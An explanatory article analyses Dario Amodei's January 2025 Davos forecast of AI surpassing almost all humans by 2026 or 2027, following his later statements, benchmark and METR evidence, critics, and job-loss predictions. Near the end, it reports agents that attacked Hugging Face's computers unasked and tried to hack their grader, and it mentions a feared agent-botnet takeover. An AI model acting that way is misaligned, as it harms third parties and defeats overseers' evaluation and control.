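# Dario Amodei at Davos in January 2025: his forecast of AI better than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027

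## What Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2025, and why

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in the week of 20 January 2025, he told several audiences that AI would soon be better than almost all humans at almost everything. On a Forum panel, he guessed that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. He also talked about jobs, China, chip exports and safety rules, and much of what he said about them depends on this forecast.

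Amodei trained as a biophysicist and moved into AI in late 2014. He was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, as his host recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* two months after Davos. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other people from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2024, and in January 2025 the company was negotiating a $2 billion funding round at a valuation of $60 billion, according to an Ars Technica report shared in Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*. Slashdot readers pointed out the same day that raising money gave him a strong reason to make such forecasts. But he had already made this one the previous autumn, in nearly the same words, and had explained his reasoning.

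### Powerful AI, and why he avoids "AGI"

The fullest statement of what he was forecasting is an essay from October 2024, "Machines of Loving Grace", about the good that AI might do. Amodei writes there of "powerful AI" and gives it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most of the fields that matter, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, the internet.
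3. It takes on jobs lasting hours, days or weeks and gets through them by itself, asking questions where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.
6. The copies can work separately or team up.

He calls all this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but allowed that it might take much longer. On the Davos panel he spoke of millions of copies and, in one example, of 10 million. By January 2026 he was writing of 50 million, still around 2027, in a follow-up essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A commentary on that essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that his list leaves out robust generalization, abstraction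 and world models (internal models of how the world works). The complaint seems to be more about how to build such a system than about what it could do, since a system without those things would be unlikely to have the first property.

Amodei dislikes the usual label for such a machine, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* reported that he called it a "marketing term" on CNBC. His reason, according to the translated account in LongPort's *Claude founder* (2025), was that nobody had ever defined it clearly. TIME reported that at a dinner in Davos he also objected to the term's connotations of science fiction. The lack of a definition is the better objection, because without an agreed test a company can announce AGI whenever it likes, whereas one can at least check a system against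 six listed properties.

The phrase he used at Davos, "better than almost all humans at almost all things", is looser than the definition in his essay. It hedges twice with "almost" and doesn't list specific abilities. It also compares AI with most people, who are not biologists or programmers, so a system could meet this standard and still fall short of a Nobel laureate in biology.

### Where he spoke

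Amodei began his week at the TIME100 dinner on the evening of Monday 20 January, just after Donald Trump's inauguration in Washington. On Tuesday the 21st he spoke with Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* for about half an hour at Journal House, the paper's venue in Davos. On Wednesday the 22nd he spoke to Bloomberg News. On Thursday the 23rd he joined the Forum panel "Technology in the World", which Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, moderated. The other panelists were NATO's secretary-general Mark Rutte and executives from Salesforce, Alphabet, Pfizer and Uber.

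The CNBC interview, for the program *Squawk Box*, is harder to date. It took place no later than 22 January, the date on a summary by Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, titled *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*. LongPort, an investment app, time-stamped its article on the CNBC and Journal interviews 10:21 the same day. If that was Beijing time, it was the middle of the night in Davos, and the CNBC interview would have taken place by the 21st. Amodei's conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, took place at Zurich House alongside the Forum's meeting of 20 to 24 January, on a day that the sponsor, Zurich, does not specify. Zurich's page, *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025), is dated 29 January, but that is when it was published. They discussed export controls, energy use and living to 150, among other things.

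### What he said, and the dates that follow

Amodei was reluctant to name a year when he spoke to the Journal. He said he did not know when such systems would arrive or "if it'll be 2027". He thought it plausible that they would take longer, but not "a whole bunch longer". On the panel two days later, he was more willing to name a year. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World* (2025), he said it was "my guess", one he was "still not certain of", that such systems would exist "by 2026 or 2027". The transcript was made by a machine and garbles other passages, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* quotes the sentence in the same words, which is some reassurance. The 48-minute official recording is on the World Economic Forum's *Technology in the World* page.

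Later in the same panel, while talking about what a dictatorship might do with the technology, he said the country of geniuses would "likely" exist "in two to three years". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough* also quotes a Davos interview, without naming the interviewer, in which he was "relatively confident" about "the next 2 or 3 years".

| Occasion | Wording | Window it implies |
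|---|---|---|
| Journal, 21 January | Perhaps 2027, perhaps later, but not "a whole bunch longer" | Around 2027, with no end date |
| CNBC, by 22 January (Weights & Biases' paraphrase) | Within two to three years | By January 2028 at the latest |
| Interview in The Decoder | "relatively confident" over "the next 2 or 3 years" | By January 2028, for models that "gradually" overtake people |
| Panel, 23 January, first answer | "by 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 |
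| Panel, on the country of geniuses | "likely" in "two to three years" | January 2027 to January 2028 |

All of these forecasts fit a date in 2027, but they differ on earlier and later dates. Had such a system appeared in mid-2026, the panel's first answer would have been right and the second a little pessimistic. If one appears in 2029, both of the panel's answers will have been wrong, but the Journal's might still be right, depending on how long "a whole bunch" is. The forecast for the country of geniuses is slightly later than the first forecast, which makes sense because it is harder to build. As of early December 2026, the period forecast for it had not yet begun.

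The interview in The Decoder contains the softest version of the forecast. Amodei felt relatively confident that he would see models that assist people and "gradually get better than us at almost everything". This can be read as a process that is under way but unfinished by January 2028.

He also told the Journal about a further stage, in which AI is better than all humans at everything, "even robotics", but he said only that it would come "eventually". Windows Central's headline nonetheless put "even robotics" within three years.

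Other outlets cut more of his hedging. ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* ran under the headline "AI smarter than humans as of 2027", above a quotation in which he says that nobody knows exactly when. A second Windows Central story, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI will surpass human smarts by 2027*, also left the full hedge for further down the page. TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'* reported that he "confidently said" it. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* reduced the Journal interview to an expectation that AI would pass human intelligence by 2027. The worst case is Data Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030*, which put "better than all humans" in quotation marks, dropping his "almost". Ars Technica did better, with "could" and "shortly after 2027" in its headline.

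### The argument for the date

Amodei gave his reasons on the panel in about a minute. He had explained them at length a couple of months earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from that episode, covers most of what he left out at Davos.

His reasoning starts with his work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014. He tried making the neural networks bigger, feeding them more data and training them for longer, and they got better each time. He did not measure the effect carefully and thought it might be peculiar to speech. Early results from OpenAI's first GPT model persuaded him that language would behave the same way, and in 2020 he and his colleagues published measurements in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Later that year they found the same pattern for images, video and mathematics.

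The laws relate a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text, L, to the number of adjustable parameters in the model, N. As long as data and computing power are not in short supply, L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, where N_c is a constant and α is about 0.076. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cuts the error by about 5 percent. Similar formulas hold for data and computing power. Amodei compares model size, data and computing power to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if any of them runs out.

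This formula describes prediction error, and people have to test a model to find out how much a given drop in error improves its skill at proving theorems or debugging software. It also describes diminishing returns, since each further 5 percent drop in error requires doubling the size of the model again. On the panel Amodei talked about exponentials that start slowly and then "very quickly pick up speed", but a large part of that exponential is growth in spending, so the forecast date depends on somebody paying for it. He told Fridman that leading companies were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion and would reach a few billion in 2025, perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and probably clusters of $100 billion by 2027.

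The second part of his argument also rests on observation, though rougher. He said models had begun to match PhD students "in areas like math and programming and biology". The best figure he gave Fridman came from SWE-bench, a test made of real software-engineering tasks, on which the top score had risen from 3 or 4 percent to about 50 percent in ten months. He also described models advancing from high-school level one year to undergraduate level the next, and now starting to reach PhD level. He immediately conceded that people could "quibble with what tasks and for what", and that objection is fair, because answering graduate exam questions doesn't show that a model can do a graduate student's everyday work.

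Amodei also told the panel that his confidence had grown over the previous "three to six months". In LongPort's account, he had guessed since entering the field that such systems would come sometime in the 2020s, but his considerable doubt had shrunk a great deal only recently. Three to six months before Davos was late July to late October 2024. In that period OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So his growing confidence probably reflected real results. But it is an insider's view of the same evidence as in the second leg, so it would be a mistake to count it separately.

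Everything after that is extrapolation. If models advance another level or two, they pass the best human professionals. Amodei told Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the belief that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He guessed that scaling works because language contains a long tail of ever rarer patterns and bigger networks pick up more of them, but he called this "pure speculation". He also listed what could break the trend. The supply of good text could run out, though he expected synthetic data, or models that learn by practicing, to get around this. Models could stop improving for reasons nobody understands, or need a new architecture. Even $100 billion might not buy enough compute. He still saw "worlds where it doesn't happen in 100 years", though fewer of them all the time.

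Amodei answers doubters mostly by pointing to AI's track record. People had told him that models would learn grammar but never meaning, then sentences but never paragraphs, and each time models overcame the obstacle. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, he said on CNBC that progress was like a river meeting stones. The track record is decent evidence against any particular claim that the field has hit a wall, but weaker evidence for his 2026 or 2027 date.

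The largest jump in Amodei's argument is from three subjects to "almost all things", and he hardly discussed it at Davos. A computer or a marker can check answers in mathematics, programming and examination-style biology, which makes these subjects unusually easy to train on. Plenty of other work can't be checked this way. Amodei told Fridman he had a "strong instinct" that scaling meets no ceiling below the human level. If he is right, the other subjects will follow, but his forecast depends on that instinct.

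### What happens once the geniuses arrive

Thompson had noticed that Amodei's timelines were in years, while others at Davos spoke of decades. Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi had just said that self-driving vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to have their full effect. Amodei did not dispute that estimate. He expected the physical world and human institutions to hold AI back long after it had become clever enough.

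Amodei explained this using an idea from "Machines of Loving Grace", marginal returns to intelligence. Economists ask how much more a farm produces if it takes on one more worker while the land and tractors stay the same. At some point the extra worker adds little because the farm lacks land. Amodei similarly asked what would still limit progress if millions of brilliant minds were added and nothing else changed. His answers were the physical world, the time it takes to deploy anything, and often the law.

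His example was drug development. However good the AI, "we still need to run clinical trials", because a drug's effects in the body can't be established without testing it in one. But AI can move each question to a cheaper and quicker stage. A question that now takes a large late-stage trial might need only an early-stage one, early-stage questions might be answered in a laboratory dish, and a growing share of the work might be done in simulation. Fewer candidates would then fail in trials after years of expense. He had told Fridman that the trial system mixes needless bureaucracy with real protection, that the two are hard to tell apart, and that on balance he finds the system too slow. He also sees a lot of room for AI to exceed human ability in biology, where each specialist understands only a small part of the whole, but perhaps very little in settling conflicts between people.

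This led to his most quoted estimate, that if "we really get this AI stuff right", a hundred years of progress in areas like biology might take five or ten. That is a speed-up of ten to twenty times, which is modest compared with copies that think up to a hundred times faster than people. The marginal-returns argument explains the difference. He introduced the estimate as a guess and "not a very exact science". His estimate in the essay was slightly more cautious, at 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

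The lifespan claim depends on that number and one further assumption. Amodei thought it "not at all crazy" that human scientists, given a century, would double the human lifespan. If AI compresses that century of work, the doubling might come in five to ten years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reported the claim with this condition, while Gizmodo's headline left it out and had AI doubling lifespans within a decade. Moskvitch (2025), on the Forum's own site, broadened the forecast of compressed progress from biology to "science".

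In the essay, the five to ten years begin when powerful AI exists. If that happens in 2026 or 2027, the predicted advances in biology would arrive between 2031 and 2037, so Data Phoenix's "by 2030" is too early even on Amodei's most optimistic timeline. The lifespan part would be hard to confirm on any schedule, because even if a treatment that let people live to 150 existed in 2037, nobody would have lived to 150 on it yet.

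## How the forecast compares with AI in December 2026

In early December 2026, no AI system was better than almost all humans at almost all things. Some systems beat nearly everyone at particular tasks, including a few that Amodei had named in advance. His forecast also covered 2027, which had not yet begun.

### Whether the date moved

On 6 March 2025, six weeks after Davos, Anthropic (2025) repeated the forecast in recommendations for a national AI plan that it sent to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to its public summary, the company expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", citing "Machines of Loving Grace". In the summary, Anthropic gave 2026 as roughly the expected date, although it was only the earliest plausible date in the essay. The company also described a slightly less capable system, which only had to match Nobel laureates, and left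 out the millions of fast copies.

Amodei was much more cautious than the submission when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations a few days later. According to CFR's transcript, he expected that after "another two years, three years, maybe four years", models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners and able to do any remote work. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent and said that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

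Amodei returned to Davos in January 2026 and said he expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, according to Kahn's Fortune report, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). The same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". That essay is undated, but he probably wrote it around the middle of 2026, because he describes Anthropic's Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, as nearly a year and a half old.

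| When | Forecast | Period it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Davos panel | Country of geniuses "likely" in "two to three years" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission | "late 2026 or early 2027" | As stated |
| March 2025, CFR | Two to four years | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| January 2026, essay | "as little as 1–2 years" | January 2027 to January 2028, at the earliest |
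| Mid-2026, essay | "a year or two" more of scaling | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Amodei's forecast date was the same in January 2026 as in January 2025, but by mid-2026 it was about six months later. Even that change may not be real, because "a year or two" is such loose wording. Anthropic's early date of late 2026 has been the least accurate, since that period is nearly over.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, from the same month, included a video whose title quoted him admitting that he "didn't appreciate how fast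 AI would progress". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". This resembles his mildest claim at Davos, that models would gradually overtake people, except that he now describes it as happening.

### The forecast about code

Amodei also made a forecast with a much shorter deadline at the Council on Foreign Relations. He thought that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. He didn't say whether he meant Anthropic's code, the software industry's or the world's.

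Amodei said in mid-2026 that AI was "writing most of the code at major AI companies", and that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line. "Most" is weaker than "essentially all", and AI companies are probably well ahead of everyone else. If he had meant the world's code, this is poor support for a forecast whose deadline had already passed. If he had meant Anthropic's, the forecast of 90 percent may well have come true, but "most" could mean as little as 51 percent.

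Kahn reports that in January 2026 Amodei went further and said models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. That forecast runs until January 2027. In autumn 2026, outside investigators were interviewing people who built Anthropic's models, so the company still employed plenty of people for that work.

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and their findings suggest why the share of code is a misleading statistic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the work. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the speedup,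 and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, translates this into AI making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large speed-up, but much smaller than AI's share of the code would suggest. If writing code were the whole job and AI did 90 percent of it instantly, the work would go 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as fast. Removing about 40 percent of the work would give a speed-up of 1.7. The calculation is crude, since research also waits for computers to finish running experiments, but the gap between 10 and 1.7 is too wide for that to explain.

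Amodei had explained the gap in advance. He told his audience at CFR that a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, settle the overall design, fit it to colleagues' code and judge whether it was secure. As long as people did those things, he said, AI would make them more productive. He expected that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", but in autumn 2026 people were evidently still doing some of these tasks.

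METR's estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

### Hassabis and LeCun

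Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared alongside Amodei at Davos in January 2026 and disagreed with him. He said that week that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. According to Kahn, he gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, though not with models built exactly like existing ones, and also spoke of "five to 10 years". He thought the field might need "one or two more breakthroughs". He said existing models could not learn from just a few examples as people do or keep learning after training, lacked good long-term memory, and were still weak at reasoning and planning.

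Hassabis and Amodei disagree partly about the target. Hassabis wants AGI to show all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" allows exceptions among both people and tasks. A machine could therefore fit Amodei's description without being AGI by Hassabis's definition.

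The rest of the dispute is about the technology. Powerful AI is supposed to do an employee's work, and an employee who never learns on the job is a poor one, however clever. If continual learning requires a new idea, nobody can use a scaling curve to predict when that idea will arrive. Amodei is betting that more computing power and training will close such gaps or make them unimportant, as happened with earlier ones.

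Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He said at Davos that they have done so well "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no household robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. He thinks language models lack a world model, which would predict what will happen next and connect causes with effects. People plan by predicting what their actions will lead to, and he could not imagine agents working without doing the same. He had left Meta two months earlier to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which hopes to learn world models from video. The company aims to predict at the level of objects and concepts, whereas some video models predict every pixel.

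The robots and cars are weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because he expected robotics only "eventually". LeCun's point about agents is more relevant. Language-model agents carried out long projects in 2026, which is evidence against the strong version of his point. A weaker version, that these agents plan badly and misjudge consequences, fits some of the evidence below.

### The charge of marketing

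Both men have something to sell, and so does Amodei. When he warns about AI's immense power, he is also claiming that his own product is immensely powerful. Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay "also reads as a positioning statement", pointing to his warning that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI are a trap.

Amodei has mostly answered a related charge. At the Council on Foreign Relations, his host, Mike Froman, raised a cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of its mission was "all marketing". Amodei replied with examples of decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had funded years of research into the inner workings of models while this had no commercial value, and had published the results for competitors to use. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, it had held back its first Claude model for about six months, perhaps losing the chance to be first. In September 2026, Amodei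 wrote that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks "even when this gets us accused of hype".

This is a decent argument that he means what he says, but it gives little support to the date. A sincere person can be wrong about 2027, and people who believe in very fast progress are more likely to found AI companies. The commercial motive also explains less than it seems to, because Google sells AI too and the head of its AI laboratory gives a much later date.

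Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the reaction, asked why anyone had needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. The visit mattered because METR does not share the companies' motive, so its evidence is worth more.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Amodei's full definition of powerful AI, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives examples of what it should be able to do: prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and write difficult codebases from scratch. AI has done the first. In November 2026, it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

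A month earlier, AI had overturned a belief on which much of theoretical computer science rested. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method would need about 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof that a computer has checked line by line, and Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. The exponent in the new algorithms grows more slowly than n, so for any fixed δ it eventually falls below δn.

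These results go well past "PhD level", which Amodei said in January 2025 that models were starting to reach. They also answer part of Hassabis's objection. According to Kahn, Hassabis granted that AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures but said that coming up with important new ones was "much harder". These results don't show AI doing that, because humans posed both questions.

Medicine is a better test of ordinary professional work. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, that gave simulated patients to the AI system MAI-DxO and to generalist physicians. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency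 cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. Specialists would presumably do better than generalists on hard cases in their own fields, but Amodei compared AI with almost all humans, and nearly everyone is much worse at diagnosis than a generalist physician. His forecast has come true for diagnosing simulated patients, though the study did not test examining real ones.

The best evidence that AI has not yet reached the forecast level comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of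 benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. On an analysis of a data center, however, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

Epoch is one small employer with its own standards for good work, so the scores may not apply to other workplaces, such as an insurance office. They still show that powerful AI does not exist yet, because it is supposed to outperform the most capable humans at any remote work.

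MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites an even worse result, that AI was failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. The page dates from April, and the models have changed considerably since. Earlier work by METR had found that models can surge from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If all work behaved like that, a 5 percent success rate could come just before a steep rise. According to the page's headline, MIT's research overturns this view, and that points to a more gradual rise across the economy. This would make a sudden leap to "almost all things" in 2027 less likely and would support Amodei's word "gradually".

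### The virtual collaborator

At Davos, Amodei also described a nearer-term product, a "virtual collaborator". This agent would take on a task, work on it for hours or days, and occasionally check in with its human colleague.

Agents can now work for as long as Amodei's definition requires. In January 2026 Fortune reported that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had used a swarm of agents to build and run a web browser for a week with no human help. This is also fair evidence that AI can write a difficult codebase, another part of the definition, though a swarm working alone for a week is rather different from a colleague who checks in.

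AI agents have done less well at checking in. To know when to stop and ask, an agent has to notice that its work is poor or that it is about to do something nobody wanted. Epoch's models were bad at noticing their own poor work. Amodei pointed to an example of unwanted action from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to, the targets had nothing to do with their task, and they tried to hack the system that was grading them. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The agents may have foreseen the consequences and gone ahead anyway, though LeCun would probably attribute their behavior to a failure to foresee them.

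### Why the forecast is hard to score

"Better than almost all humans at almost all things" has no agreed test. "Almost all humans" might mean 90 percent of adults or 99.9 percent, and the result depends heavily on whether one compares AI with everybody or only with people who do the task for a living. AI passed the first standard on many professional tasks some time ago, but Epoch's results show that it clearly fails the second. "Almost all things" is even harder to test because nobody has a list of all things. One could count occupations, hours of paid work, or everything a person does in a day, though a machine without a body would be certain to fail the last of these.

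Models also become harder to measure as they improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report on public models, says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To compare a model with people, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails and people who have done the same tasks. Both become expensive when the tasks take days or weeks.

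Forecasters who want their predictions to be checkable therefore give dates for narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project uses two. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which Mowshowitz explains as one that could automate all white-collar work. The second is closer to what Amodei predicted, and many forecasters expect the first to soon build it.

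The group's own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which would have put that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75 percent. After METR's report came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

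That is a big change to base on one estimate with a range from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but too large, and put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under half. Even so, people who don't sell AI models now take Amodei's 2027 date seriously.

The group's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Amodei has spent the autumn asking everyone to do so. If they listen, powerful AI could arrive after 2027 even if he judged the technology correctly.

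## Job losses and the value of human work

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei treated the future of work mostly as a question for later. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that good enough AI would help people build better robots, and that the world would then have to discuss how to organize the economy and how people find meaning. Slashdot quoted him as saying that societies distribute wealth by having people "produce economic labor", and that people also get their sense of self-worth from this labor. "Once that idea gets invalidated," he said, everyone would have to "sit down and figure it out".

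Losing work raises separate problems of income and self-worth. A government could keep paying people who no longer work, but the payments wouldn't make them feel needed. Amodei's quoted remarks contain no estimate of job losses and no date. They also concern machines that can do physical work, which he expected only "eventually".

### The forecast about entry-level jobs

Amodei gave numbers four months later, in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years (between May 2026 and May 2030). He had in mind fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 percent a year while, at the same time, a fifth of people had no job. He also worried about the political effects, because he thinks ordinary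 people have leverage in a democracy only as long as they create economic value.

Amodei repeated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, but with different wording. In the Axios interview he said AI "could" wipe out the jobs, while in the essay he said it "will disrupt" them. The new wording is more certain but vaguer, since a disrupted job may still exist with different tasks. It is also unclear whether the one-to-five-year period restarted with the essay, which would extend it to January 2031. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

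In the same sentence, which Axios quoted, he wrote that AI might be "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years". Amodei argues that companies adopt technology slowly, much as he argued at Davos about clinical trials. That could explain why the jobs forecast runs longer than the capability forecast: a law firm might go on hiring trainees for years after a machine could outdo its partners. The jobs forecast can still start as early as the capability forecast because AI doesn't have to be better than everyone to do junior office work.

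### Whether he took it back

Amodei sounded more cheerful on 5 May 2026, when he shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". He argued that the 10 percent then expands until people are about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a change of narrative. Three weeks later Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, wrote that Altman and Amodei were "admitting they were wrong".

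Altman, who runs OpenAI, admitted he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei made no such admission in the remarks Fortune quoted. His 90 percent argument had already appeared in the January essay, as the middle stage of a story about farming. Machines took over parts of the work, farmers did ten times as much of the rest, and their wages rose. Then combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei thought AI might go the same way but would "bet pretty strongly against it".

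Speaking with Dimon, Amodei described the middle of the story but not the end, though he did warn that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". He was gloomy again within weeks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and added that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Bloomberg Law covered the piece on 11 June in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

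So he changed his emphasis but kept his forecast. Lichtenberg suggested that talk of a bloodbath might have become too damaging for Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Rogelberg pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Either motive might explain why he chose the cheerful part for that audience, but they explain the June essay less well.

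### From a capable model to a lost job

Before anyone loses a job to a capable model, a company has to adopt the model, reorganize around it, and end up wanting fewer workers. Even then, the people the company lets go may find other work that AI can't do or that customers prefer a human to do.

Amodei grants that adoption is slow. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, he said that a company of 10,000 or 100,000 people is set up to do things a certain way and takes time to change, even when its chief executive can see the potential. Programmers adopted AI fast because they are socially and technically close to the people who build it. Much of his evidence comes from programming, which is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an insurance company will adopt AI.

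*At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs* (Kahn, 2026) reported from the January 2026 meeting that other company heads think Amodei underestimates how slowly businesses will adopt AI. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a "patient" camp with similar views, which expects slow adoption because models are unreliable and companies find it hard to change how they work. Amodei replies that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology. Where established companies are slow, he expects startups to help them adopt it or put them out of business, and he thinks slow adoption will "merely buy us time".

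There is little good data to settle the dispute. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) says that adoption is still early and that governments don't yet track it quickly or in enough detail. Figures on use would also be a poor guide to employment, because a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated its call center.

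Amodei told the New York audience that a company that adopts AI can either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources it has, which "requires creativity". Meta, Amazon and Snap are among the technology companies that cited AI when they cut jobs in 2026, according to Rogelberg.

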